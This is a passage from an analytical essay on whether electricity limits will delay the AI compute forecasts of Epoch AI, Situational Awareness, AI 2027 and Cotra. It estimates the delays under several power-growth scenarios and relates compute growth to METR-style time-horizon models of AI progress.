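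Dean's figure of 550 W per H100-equivalent for late 2027 looks more accurate. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to open at the start of 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents and about 1.7 GW of IT power. That is about 450 W each, or about 545 W with a fifth added for overhead. But the Hyperion figure depends on chips that Meta has yet to install.

The 2030 figures require extrapolation. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten, so the efficiency of the record-setting sites has improved by about 1.4× a year. If the 2026 figure of 1,000 W keeps falling at that rate, it will reach about 260 W in 2030, or about 370 W at the slower 1.28× a year that Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Recent chips therefore support Epoch AI's assumption for 2030 much better than a constant 1,000 W.

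More efficient chips also make a 100 GW cluster harder to fill. If each H100-equivalent drew 300 W, the cluster would hold about 330 million of them, more than three times Epoch AI's median estimate of how many a single training run could get. A developer would probably run out of chips long before using 100 GW.

### What the 30 GW estimate counts

Dean forecast that all the world's AI chips would need 15 GW at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that they needed about 30 GW. The two figures may measure different things, so the gap is not necessarily a forecasting error.

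Epoch AI estimated power from chip sales rather than measuring electricity use. It added up the rated power of all the chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The result is the power needed to run every chip at full load at the same time, including chips that had not yet been installed.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a much lower figure for the same chips, "over 10 gigawatts". The two figures are compatible if the lower one covers only the chips, since 30 GW divided by 2.5 is 12 GW. Dean's 15 GW forecast includes overhead, so it should be compared with 30 GW rather than with the lower figure, which would make the forecast seem slightly too high.

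Electricity consumption provides a separate check on the 30 GW figure. Enlit World, an energy trade publication, reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects AI-focused data centers to triple their consumption to 465 TWh by 2030. That implies about 155 TWh in 2025, or an average of 18 GW. This is 60% of 30 GW, at the bottom of the 60–80% range that Epoch AI considers typical. The share should be somewhat low, because many of the chips arrived partway through the year.

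Dean's chip count was much closer than his power figure. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put deliveries at roughly 15 million in late 2025. Most of his error came from the power he assumed per chip. He used 1,000 W for an H100, while Epoch AI's method gives 1,750 W, and the older chips in the world's stock need even more power for the same computation.

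### Forecasts and outcomes

| Quantity | Forecast | Latest measurement or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI power capacity | AI 2027: 15 GW at the end of 2025, 29 GW at the end of 2026 | About 30 GW at the end of 2025 |
| World AI average draw | Situational Awareness: about 25 GW in 2026 | About 18 GW in 2025 |
| Largest single site | Situational Awareness: 1 GW and 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | 1.25 GW of IT power and 1.5 million in November 2026 |
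| Largest training run | Cotra: about 0.2 GW in 2025; Epoch AI: about 0.07 GW in 2025 | 0.10–0.15 GW in 2025 |
| US data centers, all uses | Epoch AI: 46 GW in 2025, 53 GW in 2026 | 45 GW at the end of 2025; Goldman Sachs expects 59 GW at the end of 2026 |
| US AI data centers | Epoch AI: just under 10 GW at the end of 2026 | Most of the 20 GW at 99 tracked sites in November 2026 |

Some of the forecast figures are interpolations. Epoch AI's 0.07 GW, for example, is based on a constant growth rate from Llama's 27 MW in 2024 to 6 GW in 2030. Cotra's 0.2 GW is the power her projected 2025 budget would need on H100s.

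Situational Awareness did best on the size of the largest site. Its entry for 2026 almost exactly matches Abilene, at about a million H100-equivalents and about 1 GW including cooling. Colossus 2 is larger, but SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share it. Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, and a 1 GW site can be used for many other tasks. The largest training runs of 2025 drew far less than the roughly 300 MW his trend implies for that year.

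His figure for all AI also looks about right. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. Another year of growth at that rate would bring the average draw to about 27 GW in 2026, compared with his 25 GW.

AI 2027 forecasts about the right number of chips but too little power. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Applying that growth to 15 million H100-equivalents gives 39 million at the end of 2026, close to the 40 million Dean expected. If the new chips need a little over 1,000 W each, the world total is now around 55 GW rather than his 29 GW. Adding his 60 million H100-equivalents for 2027 at 550 W each would bring it to almost 90 GW, about 45% more than the 62 GW he forecast.

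Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of supply was right about total American data center capacity in 2025 but far too low for AI capacity. It projected that AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023. The 99 sites in Epoch's current database, most of them in the United States, have 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including overhead. The estimate of 90 GW for all American data centers in 2030 may soon be too low as well, since Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts about 95 GW by the end of 2027.

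So far, none of the three forecasts that treat power explicitly has overestimated the electricity available to AI. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that power was already the binding constraint at the 1 GW scale, yet developers reached that scale in the year he had tentatively projected. Power may still have been the hardest thing to get, even though the largest sites were no smaller than his trend implied.

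### Delays

The record for power at a single site has grown 2.3× a year since mid-2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.9× to 2.7×. Epoch AI also lists the sites that should set the next records. Those due by early 2027 roughly follow the trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power expected from it. A line fitted to the planned sites rises 1.5× a year, so the record would double about every 20 months instead of every 10.

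Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because the trend rests on six past records and the dates of future sites are uncertain by about six months. The evidence may be even weaker because the database includes a planned site only after construction has started, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so construction of a record-breaking site due in mid-2028 could have started after Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis.

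Some sites are already behind schedule. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October, but in late November it had 770,000. Abilene was due to pass a million at the start of November and did so either on time or a few weeks late.

Goldman Sachs measures delay more broadly. In the past, 72% of the data centers scheduled to open within four quarters did so on time. It now expects about 60% of the capacity scheduled over the next year to open on time, and about 50% of the capacity scheduled over the next two years. Some of the projects that don't open on schedule were never likely to go ahead, since developers often apply in several regions and build only at the best site.

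Goldman Sachs's 95 GW forecast seems to account for delays already, so it would be a mistake to cut it by another 40–50%. The forecast includes 13.6 GW of additions in 2026, almost exactly the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW expected in the rest of the year after allowing for delays. Applying the delays a second time would give about 71 GW.

Even with delays, Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to add 36.3 GW in 2027, more than four times the 8.5 GW they added in 2025. That would require much faster construction. Goldman notes that heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as a year, from the usual 18 to 24 months after permits.

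Goldman Sachs names shortages of labor and supplies as the most common causes of delay, so its figures are only partial evidence of a power limit. A shortage of electricians, for example, can delay a building that already has a grid connection. Goldman Sachs also thinks the Mid-Atlantic, Mid-Continent and Northwest may have to turn some data centers away because they plan too little new generation. Texas and Georgia have enough new power plants on the way that their supply should tighten only slightly.

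The IEA is more pessimistic about how quickly the industry can expand. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps the main projection for 2030 close to the 2025 version, despite a surge in investment, because of bottlenecks in energy and technology supply chains. The slides list gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, and memory and advanced packaging for chips. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 also lists grid connections, packaging, memory and power equipment.

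IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that consumption by all data centers will double by 2030 and consumption by AI-focused ones will triple to 465 TWh. That is an average of 53 GW, which would require roughly 65–90 GW of capacity worldwide. AI could need that much capacity by the end of 2027 if Dean's chip forecast continues to hold. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2030 is 300 GW, more than three times as high.

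The IEA's and Goldman Sachs's forecasts are hard to reconcile. The IEA expects the world's data centers to take five years to double their consumption, while Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to more than double theirs in two years. If AI's consumption tripled in five years, it would grow by an average of 25% a year, half its rate in 2025. For that to happen, the bottlenecks would have to slow growth far more than they have so far.

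Power equipment takes longer to obtain than chip components. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the Substack writer currentclimatedp, gives the agency's lead times as five years for gas turbines, two to three for transformers and one to two for high-end memory. Building power plants at data centers is not yet a large-scale alternative to the grid. Developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site capacity but have only 5.6 GW under construction.

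### The case that chips or money run out first

Long lead times show that power is hard to add, but a shortage of memory or packaging could stop a developer sooner. Ostrovsky accepts that grid connections have been a bottleneck but expects American power supply to keep up with demand.

Chip sales, measured in computing power, are still growing by about 2.5× a year, which suggests buyers have places to put the chips. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the amount in the second quarter. If new chips are 1.4× more efficient each year, the electrical power they need grows by about 1.8× a year.

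Epoch AI also found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. This is strong evidence of a compute shortage, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a lack of chips or a lack of power, since either would give customers the same slow service and high prices.

Financing is a newer concern. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate. Two months later, a case study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

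CSIS likewise considered financing manageable. In its most aggressive scenario, American companies spend $2.35 trillion on AI data centers by 2030, and annual interest and depreciation costs rise from about $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion. By comparison, all American businesses spent $5.2 trillion on interest and depreciation in 2023. To cover the $430 billion through savings on software engineering alone, AI would have to make the average software engineer 42% more productive. CSIS also thought chip supply was manageable, since the chips would need 15–50% of the chipmaker TSMC's capacity. It concluded that supplying the 84 GW of electricity would be the hardest part.

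That calculation counts TSMC's wafers but leaves out packaging and memory, which the IEA lists among the bottlenecks. It therefore supports the view that silicon is plentiful, but doesn't show that finished chips are. The evidence is consistent with both chips and power being scarce in 2026, with the tighter limit varying by company and region.

### Chips without power, or power without chips

A direct test would compare the number of chips customers have received with the number they have switched on. A growing stock of uninstalled chips would suggest that power or construction is the limit, whereas empty racks in finished, powered data halls would suggest a chip shortage.

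A rough comparison is possible for the United States in 2025. Data centers' power needs have roughly doubled each year, so chips sold during 2025 account for about half of the world's 30 GW. If 70–84% of those chips went to the United States, the range in forecasts from the AI Futures Project and *Europe 2031*, they needed 10–13 GW there. Goldman Sachs counts only 8.5 GW of new capacity that year for data centers of all kinds.

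The gap of 2–4 GW could mean that some chips had no powered building to go into, but it is too small to show this conclusively. Operators may have put many of the chips in existing buildings in place of older servers, and chips sold late in the year take time to install. Epoch AI's overhead multiplier could also be too high for some sites. If the gap kept widening through 2026 and 2027, however, it would be hard to explain without a shortage of powered buildings.

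Satellite images are less useful for finding empty halls, because Epoch AI often infers a site's IT power from its cooling equipment, which looks the same from above whether or not the halls contain chips. Company accounts could help if they listed chips in storage separately from chips in use.

What companies do with old chips may be better evidence of whether they are short of power or chips. An H100 and its supporting equipment use about 75% more power than a GB200 for the same computation. A company with plenty of new chips but no spare power would remove working H100s to free up electricity for their replacements. If it had spare power but couldn't get new chips, it would keep the H100s running for as long as they worked.

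## How many years a power shortfall adds to each compute forecast

A power shortage delays reaching a forecast amount of compute by the time compute takes to grow enough to make up the shortfall. The faster the forecaster expects compute to grow, the shorter the delay. None of the forecasters has published such delays, so the figures below are original calculations from their growth rates. They cover three situations: developers have half the power they need on the forecast date, AI's power supply grows by only 1.5× a year from 2026, or it stops growing after 2026. Each delay is for reaching a stated amount of compute, not a level of AI ability.

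### Half the power

Suppose developers have too little power on the forecast date, and compute then keeps growing at the forecast rate. The delay is

*years of delay = ln(power needed ÷ power available) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. With half the power, the first term is ln 2, or 0.69.

- Epoch AI has training compute growing 4× a year, so the delay is 0.69 ÷ 1.39 = 0.5 years.
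- The clusters in Situational Awareness grow by half an order of magnitude (3.16×) a year, so it is 0.69 ÷ 1.15 = 0.6 years.
- Dean has the world's AI compute growing 2.25× a year, so it is 0.69 ÷ 0.81 = 0.85 years. For his leading company, whose compute grows 3.4× a year because its share of the total rises, the delay is just under 0.6 years.

Even with a tenth of the power they need, developers would reach the compute Epoch AI forecasts only 1.7 years late. The delay would be 2 years for Aschenbrenner's forecast and 2.8 years for Dean's.

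The formula optimistically assumes that growth continues at the forecast rate after the target date. If power grew 1.5× a year after that date and chips became 1.4× more efficient each year, compute would grow 2.1× a year and double every 0.9 years, whichever forecast it started from.

On the other hand, halving the power could cut compute by less than half, because operators could run their newest, more efficient chips first. Dean's 62 GW for the end of 2027 includes power for many older chips. With only 31 GW, operators running the newest chips first, at 550 W per H100-equivalent, could power 56 million H100-equivalents instead of 50 million. That would shorten the delay from 0.85 to 0.7 years.

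A developer can also train for longer. With half the power, a 72-day run takes another 72 days, or 0.2 years, which is faster than waiting half a year for more electricity. This wouldn't help much with Epoch AI's 2030 run, which already lasts about 216 days. Doubling that would add 0.6 years and bring the run close to the practical maximum of 14 or 15 months.

News reports of late data centers usually describe a smaller shortage than this. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of the capacity planned for 2026 could be late, which is much less than half of total capacity. If only half of the new chips Dean expected in 2027 had power by the end of that year, the world would have 70 million working H100-equivalents instead of 100 million, putting it about five months behind his forecast.

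The largest single sites in 2028 may have about half the compute that Aschenbrenner forecast. The biggest one that Epoch AI lists for that year is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power. If its chips are as efficient as those planned for Meta's Hyperion, it will hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, compared with Aschenbrenner's 10 million. The gap in power is much larger, since he expected a 10 GW cluster.

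### Power that grows 1.5× a year

Several projections imply growth of about 1.5× a year. A line through the planned record-breaking sites rises at that rate. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, an increase of 47%. Goldman Sachs expects power demand from all American data centers to rise from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or 1.46× a year. These are forecasts of demand or construction, so they don't rule out faster growth in supply. Gartner also expects AI servers' electricity use to grow 84% in 2026, so 1.5× a year would be slower than the current rate.

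When growth slows before the target date, the gap widens each year, and the delay is

*years of delay = ln(compute needed ÷ compute in 2026) ÷ ln(slower growth factor) − years the forecast allowed*

For Epoch AI's run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the calculation goes as follows:

1. At 4× a year, the 2030 run is 4⁴ = 256 times as large as the 2026 run.
2. Power grows 1.5× a year, energy efficiency 1.28× and run length 1.2×, the last two being Epoch AI's own assumptions. Training compute therefore grows 2.304× a year.
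3. At that rate, growing 256-fold takes 5.55 ÷ 0.835 = 6.6 years instead of 4, a delay of 2.6 years.
4. If runs stop getting longer, compute grows only 1.92× a year. The same growth then takes 8.5 years, a delay of 4.5 years.

The longer delay is probably more realistic, because training times have reportedly settled at about two months. Both figures apply if developers have already switched to 8-bit numbers. If the full doubling from that switch is still to come, each delay is about a year shorter.

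If power grows 1.5× a year from Aschenbrenner's 1 GW in 2026, it will take 5.7 years to increase tenfold and 11.4 years to increase a hundredfold. His 10 GW cluster would arrive in about 2032, 3.7 years late, and his 100 GW cluster in about 2037, 7.4 years late.

Those delays are in reaching a given number of gigawatts. The delays in compute are the same only if each H100-equivalent keeps using 1 kW, as Aschenbrenner assumed. If chips become 1.4× more efficient each year, compute grows 2.1× a year. A cluster then reaches 10 million H100-equivalents after 3.1 years and 100 million after 6.2 years, so the delays shrink to 1.1 and 2.2 years. These smaller figures matter more for AI timelines because AI progress depends on compute.

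*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a less extreme forecast, in which the largest system in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost $200 billion. A 1 GW site whose power capacity grew 1.5× a year would reach 9 GW about 1.4 years later than forecast.

Dean's forecast slips much less, because only a year of it is left:

1. His world total at the end of 2026 is 29 GW and 40 million H100-equivalents. Growth of 1.5× adds 14.5 GW in 2027 instead of his 33 GW.
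2. At 550 W each, that is enough for 26 million new H100-equivalents, which brings the total to 66 million.
3. Another 21.8 GW arrives in 2028. With chips that are 1.26× more efficient, that is enough for 50 million more.
4. The world therefore passes 100 million about two thirds of the way through 2028, a delay of 0.7 years.

AI power capacity has grown much faster than 1.5× a year since the end of 2024, and the world probably has around 55 GW now. If it had grown only 1.5× a year, the delay would be 0.9 years. Growth of 1.5× from 55 GW would add 27 GW in 2027, enough for 50 million H100-equivalents at Dean's wattage. Since his chip count has been about right, the world would pass 100 million H100-equivalents only a month or two late.

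### No more power after 2026

If power stops growing, compute can still increase as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's 256-fold increase would take 22.5 years if efficiency improves 1.28× a year, a delay of 18.5 years. At the 1.4× annual improvement of leading chips, the delay would be 12.5 years. Longer training runs could provide a one-time increase in compute, but they can't keep getting longer for decades.

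If power stayed at its 2026 level, a cluster would never grow beyond its 2026 size under Aschenbrenner's assumption of a constant 1 kW per H100-equivalent. If compute per watt instead improved 1.4× a year, the cluster would reach 10 million H100-equivalents 4.8 years later than he forecasts and 100 million 9.7 years later.

For a worldwide fleet, the delay also depends on how fast operators replace old chips. Fitting Dean's 100 million H100-equivalents into 29 GW would require an average of 290 W each. New chips would reach that level in about 2030 if their efficiency improved 1.26× a year from his 550 W in 2027. But if operators replaced a quarter of the fleet each year, measured by power, the average would lag behind the newest chips, and the total would not reach 100 million until early 2032, a delay of about 4.1 years.

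| Compute forecast | Forecast date | Delay with half the power on that date | Delay if power grows 1.5× a year from 2026 | Delay if power stops growing after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2030 | 0.5 years | 2.6 years (4.5 if runs stop getting longer) | 18.5 years |
| Situational Awareness: 10 million H100-equivalents in one cluster, at a constant 1 kW each | 2028 | 0.6 years | 3.7 years | Never arrives |
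| The same, with efficiency rising 1.4× a year | 2028 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Situational Awareness: 100 million in one cluster, at a constant 1 kW each | 2030 | 0.6 years | 7.4 years | Never arrives |
| The same, with efficiency rising 1.4× a year | 2030 | 0.6 years | 2.2 years | 9.7 years |
| Dean: 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide | End of 2027 | 0.85 years | 0.7 years | 4.1 years |

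Having half the power it needs would be a mild shortage for a 2030 forecast but a severe one for Dean's. If power grows 1.5× a year, Dean's forecast would have 70% of the power it needs at the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would have 5 GW in 2030.

### Converting the shortage for brain-anchored models

Cotra's model forecasts no delay in any of these situations, because available power isn't one of its inputs. To model a delay, a user has to replace the model's growth in affordable compute with the growth that power allows, wherever that is slower.

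Cotra's short-horizon estimates, for example, center on about 10³⁰ FLOP. In her original model, the largest affordable run is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and grows 1.87× a year, so it reaches 10³⁰ in 2037. If energy efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, as FLOP per dollar does in her model, that run needs about 15 GW of power.

- With half of that power, the run is 0.69 ÷ 0.63 = 1.1 years late. The delay is longer than in the other forecasts because Cotra expected compute to grow more slowly.
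- If power grows 1.5× a year from 1 GW in 2026, there is no delay. Power and efficiency together then allow compute to grow 1.98× a year, faster than Cotra's budget does.
- If power stays at 1 GW, the run has a fifteenth of what it needs in 2037. Efficiency grows only 1.32× a year, so making up the difference takes about 10 years.

Cotra's original spending forecast is therefore compatible with power growth that would set Epoch AI's forecast back by years. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a newer forecast built from the same two inputs, is more exposed to a power shortfall. In it, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training systems has grown 2.35× a year and that computation per dollar improves about 1.4× a year. His compute trend of 3.55× a year takes the largest run from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 5 × 10²⁸ in 2028. If power grew 1.5× a year and efficiency 1.4×, the same increase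 would take 3.4 years, a delay of 1.4 years.

Nesov is mainly concerned with limits on spending. He thinks a $140 billion training system is possible in 2028, but a $770 billion one in 2030 probably isn't unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as computation per dollar, which improves 1.4× a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth he expects between 2022 and 2028 would take 22 years. Energy efficiency also improves about 1.4× a year, so a freeze on power would slow compute growth about as much as a freeze on spending.

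The two delays can't be added together, because only the tighter limit matters. In a discussion of the post, Nesov and a commenter who modeled chip production settled on compute growth of about 1.55× a year from 2028 to 2045 if AI has no breakthrough. With chips improving 1.4× a year, power would need to grow by only about 11% a year, so a power supply growing 1.5× a year would cause no delay.

### How developers divide the power

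The delay for Epoch AI's run assumes that the largest run's power grows at the same rate as AI's total power, but it could grow faster if that run took a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's 2024 supply estimate had American AI capacity growing 47% a year, almost exactly the slower rate used here, and still allowed 8 GW for one run in 2030 by giving it 26% of the total.

Because the total is now larger, the largest training run would need a much smaller share of it. If the world's 55 GW grows 1.5× a year, it will reach about 280 GW in 2030. A 6 GW run would then use 2% of the total, or 6% if runs don't get longer and the 2030 run needs 17 GW. On Epoch AI's trend, the largest run of 2026 uses about 0.3%.

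OpenAI's fleet had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025 and would reach about 14 GW at the end of 2030 if it grew 1.5× a year. A 6 GW training run would use over 40% of that for months, so the company would have to give up a large part of its experiments or its service to customers. It would probably also have to link several sites. Epoch AI projects that the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

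Developers could start concentrating power on a single training run right away. Nesov calculates that the Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times what Epoch AI's trend implies for 2026. If power then grew 1.5× a year, a developer would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP only 0.7 years late, or 2 years late if runs stopped getting longer. This works only until the training run uses all of the fleet that the company can spare.

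Competition lengthens the delay. If the best-supplied company had a sixth of American AI power instead of the third that Epoch AI assumed, the largest training run would have half as much power, adding half a year to the forecast. If the country also had only half the expected AI power, the delay would be a year.

Aschenbrenner expected several companies to build giant clusters. Four 10 GW clusters would need 40 GW in 2028. The 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks have about 20 GW of capacity including overhead, and would have 46 GW by 2028 if that capacity grew 1.5× a year. The four clusters would leave about 6 GW of that for serving customers.

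Competition for power could be worse locally than national totals suggest, because developers often want power from the same grids. Works in Progress reports that ERCOT, which supplies most of Texas, including Abilene, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028. PJM, the country's largest grid, failed to buy enough future generating capacity in 2025 to cover its projected demand. A company in either region might get much less power than a national growth rate suggests, while one with a site elsewhere gets all it asked for.

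### Building abroad and using better chips

Developers can look for power abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes tightening limits on grid capacity, permits and political support in the United States, while Gulf states offer energy and capital. *Europe 2031* counts almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects outside the United States, China and Europe, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates and 5 GW in India.

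For the industry, that is less than one year's growth, since a world total rising 1.5× from 55 GW adds 27 GW in 2027. One company could benefit far more. At the same growth rate, the largest site in the world would not reach 5 GW until 2030, so a developer with exclusive use of the Emirati campus before then could have the largest cluster. However, Josh You of Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the buildout.

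Better chips shorten the delay only if they improve faster than the forecaster assumed, because forecasts already include some improvement. Raising Epoch AI's assumed improvement from 1.28× to 1.4× a year reduces the delay in its 2030 run from 2.6 to 2 years, or from 4.5 to 3.5 years if runs stop getting longer.

Estimates for the next generation differ by more than that. Another Tom's Hardware article calculated that Elon Musk's target of 50 million H100-equivalents at xAI would take 35 GW with H100s and 9.4 GW with Nvidia's Rubin chips, a 3.7-fold improvement. Dean expected Rubin to be only 1.8 times as efficient as the H100. His figure includes the rest of the data center, whereas the 9.4 GW covers only the chips, so the saving at a working site may well be smaller than 3.7-fold.

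### Longer lead times

Construction time causes a different kind of delay. In 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a project and using the result. They applied this estimate to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. On that trend, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it in about 2035.

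| What the company has to do | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 years |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

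A five-year delay in going from $15 billion to $1 trillion makes sense if the delays accumulate, though it looks too long for less than two tenfold steps. Each 2.2-fold increase takes a year at first and raises the lead time by about a third of a year. The first increase therefore takes a third of a year longer than it used to, the second takes two thirds of a year longer, and so on. Five increases multiply $15 billion by 52, to almost $800 billion, and add 5.1 years.

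Power explains little of those five years. OpenAI's $15 billion was already in the range that requires building very large data centers and power plants, with a lead time of 2–3 years. In the table, only a new chip factory makes the lead time longer.

Investor caution turns a long lead time into slower growth. A new factory takes 4–5 years, so if investors had committed the full trillion dollars in 2025, the chips could have been ready by about 2030. Edelman and Ho argue that nobody will do this, because a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much and the returns are very uncertain. Investors prefer to expand tenfold, see how much the new models earn, and then decide whether to continue. Each decision has to wait for the previous project to finish, so the delay comes from construction time and caution together and can't be divided neatly between them.

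Lead times have since changed in both directions. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion to open in late 2029 or 2030, but the current estimate for its first 1.7 GW is the start of 2028. Power plants, though, have become harder to build quickly. Edelman and Ho chose a lead time of 2–3 years, the low end of the historical range, because they thought demand from AI might overcome some of the usual bottlenecks. The IEA's lead time for gas turbines alone is now about five years, as long as for a new chip factory. Companies can build factories and power plants at the same time, so this wouldn't double the delay, but power could hold up a project even if the chips were ready.

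Edelman and Ho were confident about the direction of the effect but much less sure of its size. They wrote that lead times might plausibly rise by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, which is hard to reconcile with the full year they use elsewhere. If the delays accumulate in the same way, a rise of 8 months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster by about 3.4 years, to about 2034, and a rise of 4 months would delay it by about 1.7 years, to about 2032.

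They gave several reasons why the slowdown might be smaller still. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if they could predict its value from better benchmarks or economic scaling laws. Companies can apply for permits before they have the funding, and some can build much faster than usual, as xAI did in Memphis. A government program could pay to shorten the schedule, and robots might eventually speed up construction. But the slowdown could also be larger, because the estimate leaves out some possible bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

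The analysis also covers a company's whole stock of compute, not its training runs. Edelman and Ho thought leading developers could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of that stock. After that, they expected growth in training compute to slow too.

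## How far the arrival dates of advanced AI move when compute slows

How much a power shortage delays advanced AI depends mostly on whether software progress also needs compute. If a shortage cuts the growth of training compute from 4× to 2.1× a year but algorithms keep improving 3× a year, effective compute grows 6.3× a year instead of 12×. On a logarithmic scale, progress is then about three quarters as fast. If researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, the shortage also slows software, and overall progress could fall to just over half its original speed.

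### A model in which ability follows compute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an AI's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of leading models doubled about every seven months.

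Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected this trend to compute with two equations:

*time horizon = F(software × training compute)*

*growth rate of software = constant × (experiment compute)^λ ÷ (software)^β*

F can be any smooth function. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. The rest follows in five steps:

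1. On a logarithmic scale, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of software and training compute.
2. Time horizon grows at some multiple of that sum. The multiple is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. Software growth settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If software grows faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than extra experiments can make up for, and growth slows down again. The adjustment takes months.
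4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate. Time horizon then grows at a multiple of that one rate.
5. Time horizon and research compute have both grown steadily for years, so the multiple must have stayed constant. That makes F a power law.

Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025 and found that it grew almost exactly as fast as the time horizon, about 3.3× a year. If the power law between the two continues to hold, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

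The test of the power law used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family has models of several sizes that use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. If the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, each family should form a straight line on logarithmic scales, and all the lines should have the same slope. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. Correcting for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data raised this to 95%. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times more effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

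This supports the model but doesn't prove it. The data covered only two families, the researchers measured Llama's time horizons less carefully than METR normally does, and the lines flattened somewhat at the top.

The time horizon is also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises nearly in line with the logarithm of human time, which is roughly what the power law requires. But if AI crossed the 2-to-30-minute range with little extra compute, the historical trend overstates how much future increases in compute will lengthen the horizon.

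### Delays from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that spending after 2030 would grow as fast as in the last year of the projections. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

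If compute growth slows, an AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the compute trend continues. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability are shorter at any given time, so more of the progress toward one-month tasks happens after growth slows.

These delays come from a spending plan and are unrelated to power. Like Nesov's limits on spending, they can't be added to the delay from a power shortage.

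If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that extra compute helps less as models grow, the projected delay in AI completing one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more hardware. The second equation includes experiment compute but not researchers, so adding a million AI researchers would not speed up software progress in the model. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecast is accurate only until such a singularity begins, if one does.

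### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes researchers as well as compute. It divides the future into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI developer's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the human researchers obsolete too. In the third, AI improves itself, possibly as far as superintelligence.

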